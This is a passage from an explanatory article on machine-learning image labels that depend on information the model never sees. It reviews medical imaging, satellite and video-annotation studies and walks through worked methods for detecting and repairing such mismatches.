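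He also found signs that the explanations were not based on inspecting the video. Excluding scene descriptions, which don't need timestamps, 33.1% of the explanations mentioned no specific time. For yes-or-no questions with the answer "no", the figure was 46.1%, even though confirming that an event never happened requires checking the whole video. Explanations can lack timestamps for other reasons, but a writer who had only a summary might well leave them out.

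### Rewriting the explanations

Kulkarni first converted all timestamps to seconds, because the annotations used four notations. He then had another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewrite every explanation. The model received the video, the question, the official answer and the old explanation. Each new explanation had to have five parts: the scene, what to look for, evidence with timestamps, the reasoning and a conclusion.

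The rewriting model could not change the official answer. A program rejected any explanation that lacked a required part, was too short or copied the answer word for word, and the model tried again until its text passed. Afterwards, 99.8% of the explanations outside scene descriptions cited at least one specific time.

This procedure gives the rewriting model the video, which Gemma lacked. But the model is also given the answer and has to find evidence for it, like a pathologist who has seen the second stain and then looks for the right shape in the first. It has to justify the official answer even when that answer is wrong, and Kulkarni deliberately left wrong answers in place, including those about a collision that never happened. He acknowledges that his checks cover the structure of the explanations but don't verify the observations they cite.

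To measure the benefit, Kulkarni trained the same 9-billion-parameter model once on answers alone and once on rewritten explanations with answers. Adding the explanations raised the number of correct answers from 134 to 136 on 140 yes-or-no questions, and from 66 to 70 on 70 multiple-choice questions. The model's score for similarity to the reference text fell from 0.697 to 0.646 on yes-or-no questions that also asked for an explanation, and rose by about 0.02 on open questions and scene descriptions.

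These results suggest that the rewritten explanations helped a little with choosing the right answer, but they don't show that the original explanations did harm, because Kulkarni did not train a model on those. Zhang and colleagues did train a different model on the original explanations, and its mean score across the ten tasks was 53.9, compared with 52.9 for training on answers alone. So the original explanations also seem to have helped slightly, despite their defects.

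Even a direct comparison of old and new explanations would not isolate the effect of the hidden descriptions, because the rewriting also standardised the timestamps, added evidence and made the explanations about two to four times as long. A cleaner test would remove only the references to descriptions, although it would still miss details that Gemma took from a description without citing it.

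## Whether labels should record the truth or only what the image shows

Several of the teams described so far tried to improve their labels by removing information. They deleted comparisons from X-ray reports, names from captions and unrecognisable cells from a test set. A developer could object that labels should record the truth, because a patient wants to know whether she has cancer, whether or not an annotator could see it in the image.

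The argument for labelling the truth has three premises: users want information about the world; better sources, such as a 3D scan or a tissue sample, come closer to the facts than a person looking at the model's input; and models can find signals in the input that people miss. If the third is right, restricting labels to what people can see needlessly restricts the model too. The first two premises are usually easy to accept, so the argument depends mostly on the third, which researchers can test.

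### Eye photographs labelled from 3D scans

Diabetes can make the macula, the central part of the retina, swell, which can damage sight. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a 3D scan, measures the thickness of the retina directly, but it costs too much for routine screening. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye instead, and graders look for hard exudates, small deposits that often accompany swelling. Exudates are a poor guide to whether the macula is swollen. In one earlier study, only 42% of patients with exudates had swelling on OCT.

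Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues trained a network on 6,039 fundus photographs from a hospital in Bangkok (*Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, 2020). The network received only the photographs, but the labels came from optical coherence tomography (OCT). An eye counted as swollen if its retina was at least 250 micrometres thick at the centre.

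On 1,033 new photographs, the network found 85% of the swollen eyes and correctly identified 80% of the others as not swollen. Three retinal specialists who graded the photographs found 82–85% of the swollen eyes but correctly identified only 45–50% of the others. About 27% of the eyes were swollen, so at these rates the network would wrongly label about 150 eyes as swollen, and a specialist would wrongly label between 375 and 415.

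This is strong evidence that the photographs contain information about thickness that specialists don't use. The network could instead have relied on a proxy elsewhere in the picture, so Varadarajan and colleagues blacked out everything except a circle around the fovea, the centre of the macula. A network trained on circles with a radius of one optic-disc diameter reached an AUC above 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the whole photograph. Most of the usable evidence therefore lies where the swelling occurs, although the experiment doesn't show which features of that area the network uses.

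A second test used 990 photographs from the United States, taken with a different camera. The network found only 57% of the swollen eyes because Varadarajan and colleagues had set its threshold to match the graders' sensitivity, which was 55% on these photographs. At that threshold, the network cleared 91% of the other eyes, while the graders cleared 79%. The network's advantage therefore held up in a new population, but a clinic would have to choose its threshold in advance, and this test doesn't show how well that would work.

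The study compares a network with people, not two kinds of training label, because nobody trained the same network on the specialists' grades. A network trained on those grades would probably have raised many of the same false alarms, since the specialists called at least half of the unswollen eyes swollen.

### Strokes on CT labelled from MRI

When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, the tissue the artery supplies begins to die. The dead area, called an infarct, is hard to see on a CT scan in the first few hours but shows up clearly on diffusion MRI. Many hospitals can do only CT at short notice.

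Gauriau, Bizzo and colleagues (2023), in *Head CT deep learning model is highly accurate for early infarct estimation*, used scans from 3,566 patients who had both a CT and an MRI. They outlined each infarct on the MRI, transferred the outline to the CT and trained a model to reproduce it from the CT alone. They tested the model on 150 CT scans, 90 of which came from patients with infarcts in the region of one large artery.

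The model detected 96% of these infarcts, while three neuroradiologists detected 61–66%. But it also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 72% compared with their 90–92%. The comparison is fairer at a threshold of 1 mL of estimated infarct volume, where the model detected 82% with a specificity of 92%. The model also correctly sized 29 of the 30 infarcts larger than 50 mL, a limit that treatment trials have used to select patients. The neuroradiologists correctly sized 7 to 14 of them.

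Performance was much worse on a wider set of 364 scans, which included those 150 and added infarcts in other parts of the brain. The median infarct in this set was 8.8 mL, compared with 29.6 mL in the 150. The AUC for detecting an infarct was 0.68 for infarcts of any size and 0.97 for those above 70 mL. The Dice score of the outlines (the F1 score computed over image points) was 0.36 for infarcts of any size and 0.80 for those above 70 mL.

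Although all these labels came from the same instrument, the model could recover the large infarcts from CT but often missed or misplaced the small ones. The systematic review *Deep learning in acute ischemic stroke imaging* warns against treating high accuracy in CT detection as evidence that a model can outline a lesion reliably.

### Prostate cancer labelled from tissue

The eye and stroke studies don't show whether truth labels train better models than labels made by people looking at the input. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly. It used MRI scans of 115 men who later had their prostates surgically removed, with scans from 75 of them used for training.

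For each man, Bhattacharya and colleagues had a radiologist's outlines of suspicious areas on the MRI and a pathologist's outlines of cancer on slices of the removed tissue, which software mapped onto the MRI. Two more sets of labels came from a program that reads tissue slices. The team checked the radiologists' outlines against the tissue and relabelled those without cancer as normal, so even these labels depended partly on information outside the MRI.

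They trained four kinds of network on each set of labels. The table gives the AUC for detecting cancer. For the 40 remaining surgery patients, the test labels were the pathologist's outlines. For a separate group of biopsy patients, the test labels were radiologists' outlines confirmed by biopsy.

| Network | Surgery patients, trained on radiologist labels | Surgery patients, trained on pathologist labels | Biopsy patients, trained on radiologist labels | Biopsy patients, trained on pathologist labels |
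|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPCNet | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| branched U-Net | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

According to the abstract, models trained on radiologists' labels did worse than models trained on labels from tissue. For the surgery patients, this held for two of the four networks when the pathologist made the tissue labels, and for three when the program made them. U-Net did best with radiologists' labels. The scores varied so much between patients that each average for the surgery group is uncertain by roughly 0.03 to 0.05, about as large as most of the differences. So the study doesn't establish whether truth labels are better or worse for training.

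The tissue labels also left out some real lesions. Bhattacharya and colleagues discarded every lesion smaller than 250 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 6-millimetre cube, partly because MRI is unlikely to show lesions that small. They were also concerned about errors of 2 to 3 millimetres in mapping tissue onto the MRI. A 3-millimetre sideways shift would put half of a 6-millimetre cube's labelled volume in the wrong place.

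### Buildings found in coarse satellite images

*High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2* (Sirko, Brempong and colleagues, 2023) offers the best evidence that a model can recover detail that seems too small for its input. The researchers used a teacher model to find buildings in images with 50-centimetre pixels. They then trained a student model on about 10 million examples to reproduce the teacher's output from Sentinel-2 images, whose pixels are at least 10 metres wide. On human-drawn test labels from Africa, the student scored 79.0% mIoU and the teacher 85.5%.

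The student had an advantage over the mapping agency's model because it received up to 32 images of each place. These images are slightly offset from one another, so together they can be used to locate objects smaller than a pixel. Suppose a pixel covers the ground from 0 to 10 metres, and a 5-metre roof fills half of it. The pixel's brightness is the same whether the roof lies at 0–5 or 5–10 metres. A second image in which the pixel covers 5 to 15 metres distinguishes the two positions, because only a roof at 5–10 metres would fall inside that pixel.

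Sirko and colleagues' student reached an mIoU of 76.7% when given 32 different images and 71.7% when given 32 copies of one image. A label that a model can't recover from one image may therefore be partly recoverable from several.

Sirko and colleagues also varied the sharpness of the labels while keeping the input the same. The mIoU was 76.2% with 4-metre labels, 75.6% with 2-metre labels and 76.8% with 50-centimetre labels. They conclude that sharper labels help, but the differences are small and the 2-metre labels gave the lowest score. All three versions came from the teacher, so the experiment can't show how well a student would perform if trained on labels that people drew on the Sentinel-2 images.

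### Thresholds based on what people see

The main objection to truth labels, developed earlier in theory, is that training teaches the model to guess when the input can't determine the label. A second objection, which applies even when the guesses are good, is that people often act on a model's output using a threshold that somebody set with a particular method of observation.

In tumour grading, for example, the cut-offs for mitotic figures come from counts in H&E, the standard stain. When the pathologists in the study by Ganz and colleagues could also see PHH3, the average number each marked per image rose from 20.5 to 29.0, or 42%. If a grading scheme assigns a higher grade from 10 mitotic figures upwards, a tumour with 8 by the usual count would have about 11 after a 42% increase, and would get a higher grade although the tumour itself had not changed.

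Defenders of truth labels can reply that doctors should update the cut-off, and some researchers have proposed using PHH3 in grading. But a model that receives only H&E would find some of the additional cells that PHH3 reveals, miss others and count lookalikes, so its counts might fit neither the old cut-off nor one based on PHH3.

In the eye and stroke studies, the thresholds used to select patients for treatment trials are a reason to prefer the truth labels. Most of the major trials of drug injections for macular swelling selected patients by macular thickness on OCT. Stroke trials selected patients by infarct volume, which doctors usually estimated from MRI or a specialised CT method. Exudates in the eye and faint shadows on ordinary CT were only substitutes for these measurements. A good rule is therefore to label with the measurement the decision depends on, whether or not it is the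 one closest to the biology.

A better instrument can also add features that have nothing to do with the truth. Most of the sharp images that Sirko and colleagues used showed tall buildings at an angle, which displaced their roofs. The labels therefore depended on the position of a satellite whose images the student never received, and its predictions for Manhattan were blurred. Sirko and colleagues fixed this by giving the student the viewing angle during training and setting it to zero when the model was used. A sharper image also doesn't guarantee a correct label, as Manzini and colleagues acknowledge about their drone labels, which no inspector had checked on the ground.

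### Invisible to people or absent from the image

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that people can't see something in an image with the claim that the image doesn't contain it. A developer can test the first claim by showing annotators the image, but the second covers every possible method of reading the image, including ones nobody has invented.

Critics of truth labels tend to show that people can't read the label from an image, then infer that the image doesn't contain the information. This inference can fail badly. A developer who took the retinal specialists' grades as the limit of what a photograph can show would have wrongly concluded that photographs can't distinguish most eyes with exudates from swollen ones. Likewise, the mitosis panel's failure to recognise some cells doesn't prove that the images lack the information needed to identify them.

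Defenders make the opposite mistake when they assume that because a model has found one hidden signal, other hidden labels are learnable too. The stroke model detected an infarct of more than 125 mL that all three neuroradiologists had missed, but that did not guarantee it could detect small ones.

A model's success is also more conclusive than its failure when testing the second claim. If a model predicts the label on new data better than chance, and no proxy cue explains this, the image must contain some information about the label. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the model may have had too few examples. Sirko and colleagues' student model had an mIoU of 69.1% when trained on 1% of the data (about 100,000 examples) and 76.6% when trained on all of it. Someone who stopped at 1% could easily have blamed the whole shortfall on pixel size. Varadarajan and colleagues' network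 was also still improving as they added data.

Good results need careful interpretation too. The student estimated building heights with an average error of 1.5 metres, and Sirko and colleagues don't know how. It may have used the length of shadows, or small offsets between colour bands that the satellite records at slightly different moments. It also received each place's latitude and longitude, so some of its accuracy could come from learning how tall buildings usually are in an area. Location would then be a proxy cue that could mislead the model about a new tower that is unusually tall for its area.

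### Choosing the test labels

A developer has to make the same choice for the test set, and the answer can differ from the one for training. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 eye photographs, a 3D scan of every eye, and a panel of experts who judged the photographs without the scans. The clinic is comparing model A, which imitates the panel closely, with model B, which has learned a faint cue that the panel misses.

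| Eyes | Number | Flagged as swollen by model A | Flagged as swollen by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| swollen, and the panel says swollen | 120 | 115 | 110 |
| swollen, but the panel says healthy | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| healthy, but the panel says swollen | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| healthy, and the panel says healthy | 740 | 10 | 20 |

Against the panel's labels, model A makes 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 30 errors (97% accuracy) and model B makes 10 + 40 + 40 + 20 = 110 (89%). Against the scans, model A makes 5 + 75 + 50 + 10 = 140 errors (86%) and model B makes 10 + 40 + 20 + 20 = 90 (91%). The clinic wants to find swollen eyes, so it should prefer model B, even though model A scores 8 points higher against the panel's labels.

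Labels from the scans can understate how well a model reads photographs, as the labels from the cut avocados did. If 30 of the swollen eyes look exactly like healthy ones in the photographs, 3 of the 9 percentage points that model B loses are due to the limits of the photographs.

The panel's labels can hide the fact that a camera is useless. If every photograph were too blurred to show swelling, the panel might call all 1,000 eyes healthy. A model that always answered "healthy" would then score 100% against these labels while missing all 200 swollen eyes.

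Real examples of such a swap are less clear. In the mitosis study, two versions of the small H&E detector were tested on the thirteen pathologists' regions, and each beat the other on the kind of label it had been trained on. But the differences were about as large as the spread between runs, and the ranks did not swap on the competition regions. In the prostate study, training SPCNet on pathologist labels gave the higher score for surgery patients but the lower one for biopsy patients. Those two tests used different men as well as different labels, so the labels may not be the reason.

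Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the predictions of all their SPCNet models overlapped best with the radiologists' outlines, whichever labels the models had trained on. They attribute this to radiologists outlining the cancers that stand out most on MRI. Test labels based on what people see can therefore make every model look better by leaving out the hard cases.

If a developer can collect both kinds of test label, reporting both scores is worthwhile. The score against the truth shows how useful the system would be, and the score against input-only labels shows how well the model reads what people can read. Scoring the people against the truth also helps, as the eye and stroke studies did. In the example, the panel would get 86%, so model B, unlike model A, adds something the panel can't provide.

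### Reference standards and blinding

Medical researchers evaluate a new test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Reviewers who use QUADAS-2, a widely used checklist for judging such studies, check whether the reference standard is likely to be correct, whether the people who interpreted one test knew the result of the other, and whether too much time passed between the two.

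One danger is incorporation bias, which arises when the test under evaluation helps determine the reference result, so that the two agree more often than they should. For a vision model, this happens when the image it receives is also used to decide which cases count as positive.

Stroke studies have labelled CT scans both ways. Gauriau and colleagues took their infarct labels from MRI, so a stroke counted even if the CT showed nothing. In *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT within 16-hours*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2023) had three neuroradiologists outline infarcts on the CT itself. They trained a model on the most experienced neuroradiologist's outlines and tested it against those of the other two. This design can test whether a model agrees with experts, but not whether it finds strokes they miss.

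*Automated ischemic stroke lesion detection on non-contrast brain CT* describes labels that mix the two approaches. Five neurologists outlined the lesions visible on CT while consulting the MRI for confirmation. If developers use such labels to measure how many strokes a model finds, the result leaves out strokes that nobody could see on CT. The neurologists also knew where the MRI showed damage, so hindsight bias may have led them to outline lesions they would not have seen on CT alone.

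The prostate study has a similar problem in its biopsy patients. The test labels covered only areas that a radiologist had outlined on the MRI, so a cancer that a model found but the radiologist had overlooked would count as a false alarm. This favours models trained on radiologists' labels. Those models did better on these patients, and Bhattacharya and colleagues say this is because the training and test labels came from the same source.

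Blinding protects both kinds of label, but the information to withhold differs. Annotators who make truth labels from an MRI should not know what the model or a reader concluded from the CT, while those who make input-only labels from the CT should not see the MRI. Gauriau and colleagues withheld all other images and clinical information from their neuroradiologists. This makes the comparison with the model fair, but it probably understates how well neuroradiologists perform in practice, where they usually know the patient's symptoms.

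The reference standard may record a later state of the patient than the image shows. Gauriau and colleagues required an MRI within three hours of the CT for patients with a stroke, but allowed up to five days for patients without a stroke. An infarct can grow between the two scans, and the label then includes tissue that was still healthy when the CT was taken.

Reference standards can also be wrong. In an earlier study that Gauriau and colleagues cite, expert readers detected 91% of strokes on MRI and 61% on CT within three hours of the first symptoms. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared two standards for the same 89 prostate lesions, one based on biopsies and the other on the removed tissue. The two agreed on 69. For the other 20, the tissue gave a more serious result in 10 and a less serious one in 10. Biopsies can miss the worst part of a tumour, but some of the less serious results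 came from mapping errors or missing tissue, so neither standard was always better.

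## How to detect hidden context in a labelled dataset

A developer who downloads a labelled image dataset usually gets little information about how people labelled it. Harvey and colleagues note that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all. The developer therefore has to find out what the annotators consulted, and then whether the labels depend on it.

### What the annotators had open

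A reconstruction of the annotators' working conditions produces a list of candidates for Z, the annotator context:

1. Read the guidelines and note every source they permit, such as maps, earlier scans or neighbouring frames.
2. Open the annotation tool as an annotator would and note everything on the screen, including file names and suggested labels.
3. Check the tool's logs to see for which items the annotators opened extra material.
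4. Interview some annotators and watch them label a few items.
5. Cross out whatever the model also receives, after any cropping or shrinking of its images.

Guidelines show what annotators were allowed to use, and logs show what they opened. Neither shows which information an annotator based a label on, since a pathologist can open a second stain and ignore it.

The records are often poor. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts on data for automated driving. One, at a car maker, said teams that label their own data may pass on the details in meetings, and people easily forget them. Another complained about 140-page guidelines. Annotators often didn't know what their labels were for, so they could hardly have warned anyone that the model would lack data from a sensor they had used.

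### Blind re-annotation

In blind re-annotation, people label a sample again with the annotator context withheld. Suppose the mapping agency has 20,000 patches that its annotators labelled "house" with the help of sharper images. It could test these labels as follows:

1. Draw 400 of the "house" patches at random.
2. Mix in 400 lookalikes, which are bright patches labelled "no house", and don't tell the annotators the proportion.
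3. Have three people who have never seen the sharper images label each patch "house", "no house" or "cannot tell". Count a patch as a recognised house if at least two of them answer "house".
4. Have three other people label a different 400 houses and 400 lookalikes with the sharper images open.

Suppose the blind group recognises 280 of its 400 houses and so fails to reproduce 30% of the labels. The 95% confidence interval for a share p in a sample of n is approximately

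p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here is 30% ± 4.5 points. Between about 5,100 and 6,900 of the 20,000 labels would probably fail the same test.

Some of these failures are ordinary disagreement, which the second group's failure rate measures. If that group fails to reproduce 20 of its 400 labels, or 5%, the sharper image accounts for the other 25 percentage points, with an interval of about 20 to 30.

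The lookalikes show how often the blind group guesses "house". Suppose the group calls 60 of the lookalikes houses, or 15%, and guesses "house" at the same rate for real houses it doesn't recognise. The share r of real houses it recognises then satisfies r + 0.15(1 − r) = 0.70, so r is about 65%. Without lookalikes, people who answered "house" every time would appear to recognise every house.

A margin of m requires a sample of 1.96² p(1 − p)/m² items. In the worst case, where p is 0.5, this is 97 items for a margin of 10 points, 385 for 5 points and 2,401 for 2 points. Rare cases need their own sample, because if 1% of the houses stand under trees, a random sample of 400 will include about four of them. The interval accounts only for the choice of patches. Three other annotators might answer differently, as the low agreement among the mitosis experts suggests.

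The "cannot tell" option matters because annotators meet items that nobody could label correctly from the data. Two of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed described such items. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay the annotators. Annotators who expect to lose pay will guess, so the agency should pay the same for "cannot tell" as for any other answer. The option is much less informative in the original labelling, because annotators who see the sharper image can usually tell.

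Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, quotes a similar check of Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin photographs. A dermatologist examined 504 of them and judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labelled condition. Another 19.2% might show it but would need further testing, and 6.3% resembled it without being clearly diagnostic. The label was wrong for 3.4%, and 2.0% were classed as "other". About a quarter of the labels were therefore neither clearly wrong nor clearly supported by the photograph, and a simple count of errors would have missed them. The dermatologist apparently knew each label while judging, so hindsight bias may have raised the 69.0%.

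Blind re-annotation measures only what people can recognise, not what a model could recover.

### Models trained with and without the context

If the agency has kept the sharper images, it can train one model on the coarse image X and another on both X and the sharper image Z. The difference between their log losses on held-out patches estimates I(Y;Z|X), the information Z adds about the label Y when X is already known.

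Strictly, it estimates how much of that information a particular kind of model can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. The encrypted text contains everything in the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it. Let V be the set of models that a developer is prepared to consider, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach from X. The usable information that Z adds is

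I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z).

If V contains every possible function, this equals I(Y;Z|X). Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended Xu and colleagues' theory to this conditional case and gave a way to estimate it. Adapted to the agency, the procedure is:

1. Divide the patches into training, validation and test sets, keeping neighbouring patches together.
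2. Train a model on X and Z, and train the same design on X with zeros in place of Z.
3. Stop training each model when its validation loss is lowest.
4. Subtract the first model's average test loss from the second's.
5. Repeat with different random starting points to see how much the result varies.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 bright patches and 9,000 bare fields. Without the sharper image, the average loss is 0.97 bits on the bright patches and 0.02 on the fields, or 0.115 overall. With the sharper image, the loss on the bright patches falls to 0.05 bits and the overall loss to 0.023. The reduction averages 0.092 bits across all patches but 0.92 bits across the bright ones, so the agency should also report the result for each type of patch.

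In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) applied this calculation to online posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A list of 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.490 bits of information about the label when used alone, and added 0.482 bits when the model already had the post's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative). Sentiment therefore explained almost none of the words' predictive power. Their experiments used text, but they see no obstacle to using the method on images.

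A model trained on X should be compared with one trained on both X and Z, because comparing X alone with Z alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose X is a coarse image and Z is a note that names the building only when the image is unclear. A model trained on just the notes would do worse than one trained on just the images, although the notes contain exactly what the images lack. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about language models and therefore give X to both models.

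### Weak models and extra capacity

Suppose the loss of the model trained on X is a bits above the best possible loss, and the loss of the model trained on X and Z is b bits above its own best. The measured difference is then

I(Y;Z|X) + a − b.

A weak model can make the measured difference too large or too small. If an avocado's condition always shows in a faint tint near the stem, the true I(Y;Z|X) is zero. A small network that misses the tint but easily reads a photograph of the cut fruit could still show a difference of 0.2 bits, all of it from a. A network that can't use the second photograph makes b large, which could hide a real dependence. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), usable information depends on the model's expressiveness and built-in assumptions as well as on the data.

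The developer can vary the amount of training data and the size of the model. If the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.12 to 0.05 bits as the training set doubles twice, the labels are probably recoverable. If it stays near 0.09 bits, they probably aren't, though an even better model could still recover them.

The second trap is that a model with two inputs may do better only because it is larger, which is why the mitosis study included a large single-stain detector. Replacing Z with zeros keeps the number of parameters the same but leaves those that process Z unused. The agency could therefore also train a model that receives the sharper image of a randomly chosen other place, which uses those parameters but adds no information about the patch. Because H_V(Y|X) is the lowest loss attainable from X, the agency should compare the model that has Z with the best model it trained without the correct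 Z.

Larger models also overfit more easily, and log loss is very sensitive to overfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through a dataset of sentence pairs. Their estimate of usable information was lowest after the tenth pass, although test accuracy had declined only slightly, because the models had started assigning lower probability to correct answers long before they began to give wrong ones.

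Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates for a single input, but it is loose. With 10,000 examples and a model that never gives a label less than 1% probability, the bound at 95% confidence is at least 0.36 bits. That is about four times the agency's measured difference, so repeating the training runs is a more practical way to judge the error.

Once the procedure works, a developer can run it on each new version of a dataset. *Data Checklist* (2024) proposes automated dataset tests based on usable information, similar to software tests.

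### Hard, wrong and unrecoverable labels

Developers often look for bad labels with tools that need no context at all. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe, is a well-known example. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data and record its probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction.
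2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the items that have its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an item if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, use the most probable one.

The method assumes that all images of the same true class are equally likely to be mislabelled. Hidden context breaks this assumption because it concentrates the surprising labels among lookalikes.

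Suppose the agency applies confident learning to its 600 bright houses, 400 bright greenhouses and 9,000 fields. The model gives every bright patch a house probability of 0.6, so the threshold for "house" is also 0.6. All 400 greenhouses reach it, and the tool flags them as houses mislabelled as greenhouses, although all their labels are correct. Real outputs would scatter around 0.6, so the tool would probably flag about half of the greenhouses. If the agency deleted all 400, a model trained on the remaining patches would give every bright patch a house probability close to 1.

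Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a score for individual items, pointwise V-information, which has the same limitation. If g(y) is the probability that a model without any input gives to the label y, and g′(y|x) is the probability from a model that receives x, the score is

log₂ g′(y|x) − log₂ g(y).

"No house" has a probability of 0.94 without any input and 0.4 for a bright patch, so a greenhouse that appears as a bright patch has a score of −1.23 bits. A house carelessly labelled "no house" has the same score if it looks the same. So does a greenhouse with a faint distinguishing shadow that the model hasn't learned to use.

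Some low-scoring examples are mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the ten lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar test and judged some mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset lists as ungrammatical. But Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", which is correct but less specific. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those people recognised.

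These tools therefore help a developer choose which items to examine, but the developer needs other evidence to tell why an item looks suspicious. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Label | Second annotator with context | Annotator with the input only | Better model trained on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | rejects it | often rejects it | still predicts another label |
| hard but recoverable | confirms it | may be unable to tell | learns to predict it |
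| unrecoverable | confirms it | cannot tell | remains uncertain |

### Annotation ceilings

Another approach is to estimate how high a model could score given how much annotators disagree. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) used 5,000 pictures from LVIS, an object-detection dataset, that had two sets of human labels. They treated one set as a model's predictions and the other as the truth, swapping the roles at random, and calculated the usual detection score. Over 1,000 random samples of 500 pictures, 95% of the scores were between 62.64 and 67.52. The best current model they tested scored 66.8, and they concluded that label quality was now the main limit on LVIS.

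That conclusion is doubtful because a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If two annotators each get 90% of yes-or-no labels right and err independently, they agree on 82% of items, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on 90%. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst say that a model could also exceed their range by learning a labelling convention that most annotators share. In addition, the range is for samples of 500 pictures. For all 5,000, it would be roughly a third as wide, and the model's score would probably lie above it.

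Hidden context can instead make the estimated ceiling on accuracy too high. For the cut avocados, full agreement between annotators suggests a ceiling of 100%, but an app can reach only 94%. Agreement can reveal hidden context only if the developer measures it both with and without the context. A large drop without the context suggests that the annotators were relying on it.

### Items labelled with and without context

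If annotators had context for only part of a dataset, the developer can compare a model's errors on the two parts without collecting new labels. For example, an X-ray classifier might disagree with the label for 340 of 2,000 patients who had earlier scans (17%) and for 220 of 2,000 who had none (11%). One would expect this difference if radiologists had used the earlier scans to decide unclear cases.

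But patients with earlier scans also tend to be sicker. Suppose 1,500 of the patients with earlier scans and 500 of those without were in hospital, and the classifier's error rate is 20% for hospital patients and 8% for everyone else, regardless of earlier scans. These rates produce the same totals of 340 and 220 errors, so the difference would be due entirely to the number of hospital patients in each group.

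The developer should compare similar patients. A stronger test adds blind re-annotation, in which radiologists relabel some patients from both groups using only the current image. If the difference in error rates disappears when the developer scores the classifier against the new labels, the old labels probably caused it. If the difference remains, the images from the group with the higher error rate are probably harder to read.

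Equal error rates don't rule out hidden context either, because the radiologists may have known every patient's symptoms.

### Phrases that cite absent sources

A developer can search captions, reports and written explanations for phrases such as "compared with the previous image" or "according to the notes". The audit of traffic annotations described earlier did this. A count of matches can be too high or too low, so the developer should read a sample of the texts that match and a sample of those that don't.

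Suppose a search matches 800 of 10,000 captions. The developer reads 200 of these and finds that 150 really cite an absent source, which implies about 600 of the 800 do. She then reads 400 of the 9,200 captions without a match and finds 8 more that do, which implies about 184 in total among the unmatched captions. The dataset therefore has about 784 such captions, and the search found about 77% of them. The estimate of 184 is much less certain than the estimate of 600, because finding 8 in 400 is compatible with anything from about 90 to 360 missed captions.

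A genuine match is direct evidence that the writer used information the model won't receive. A low count of matches doesn't rule out hidden context, because writers can use a source without citing it.

### A test under deployment conditions

The developer also needs to test the model on new inputs from the place and equipment where it will run, with labels for the outcome that users care about, because none of these checks measures how it will perform in use. The test sample should include every kind of case the model will be used on. Datasets whose annotators had good context often leave some kinds out. For example, a collection of patients who had both CT and MRI excludes everyone whose doctor ordered only a CT.

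This test can show that a model relies on a proxy cue. The avocado app that relied on stickers would fall from 100% accuracy to 90% in the second shop. With 400 new avocados, the confidence interval would be about 87% to 93%, narrow enough to detect the drop.

A stable score doesn't show that the labels are recoverable. For example, the app that ignores stickers gets 94% in both shops despite the lookalikes. A drop in the score can also have other causes, such as a different camera. Blind labels for part of the new sample would help separate these explanations.

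### Which checks to run first

In order of cost, a developer would usually proceed as follows:

1. Search any text labels for absent sources, which takes about a day including the reading.
2. Reconstruct what the annotators had open, which takes a few days if they are still available. If they had nothing beyond the model input, most of the remaining checks are unnecessary.
3. Compare errors on items with and without context, if the logs or patient records identify them.
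4. Run blind re-annotation. At 30 seconds per patch, the agency's two groups of three people would need about 40 hours of work in total.
5. Train models with and without the context. This can be cheaper than re-annotation for a small classifier with stored context, but much more expensive if the developer has to buy the context again.
6. Collect a new test set under deployment conditions. This usually costs the most, but a developer should do it before anyone relies on the model, whatever the other checks found.

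## How to prevent or repair the mismatch

A developer whose labels depend on context the model will not have can change how people label, edit the finished labels, give the model more input or train it differently. She should first find out whether the labels are recoverable, meaning that a better model or more data would make it possible to predict them from the input. If they are, they are worth keeping, and several of the remedies below would make the model worse.

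### Labels from people without the context

The simplest remedy is to withhold the sharper image from annotators, so that they see only what the model will see. In the driving study described earlier, researchers similarly restricted an expert program by hiding road users outside the student model's camera view, and the student drove better.

Labels made from the input alone have two weaknesses. Annotators overlook evidence that a model could use, such as the signs of swelling in eye photographs. They also guess when they have to answer, and they may all make the same guess, as the mapping agency's annotators did when they labeled every bright patch "house".

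If annotators can choose "cannot tell from this image", they don't have to guess. If they choose it for all 1,000 bright patches, the agency can train the model to give "cannot tell" as a third answer and buy a sharper image of every patch the model labels that way.

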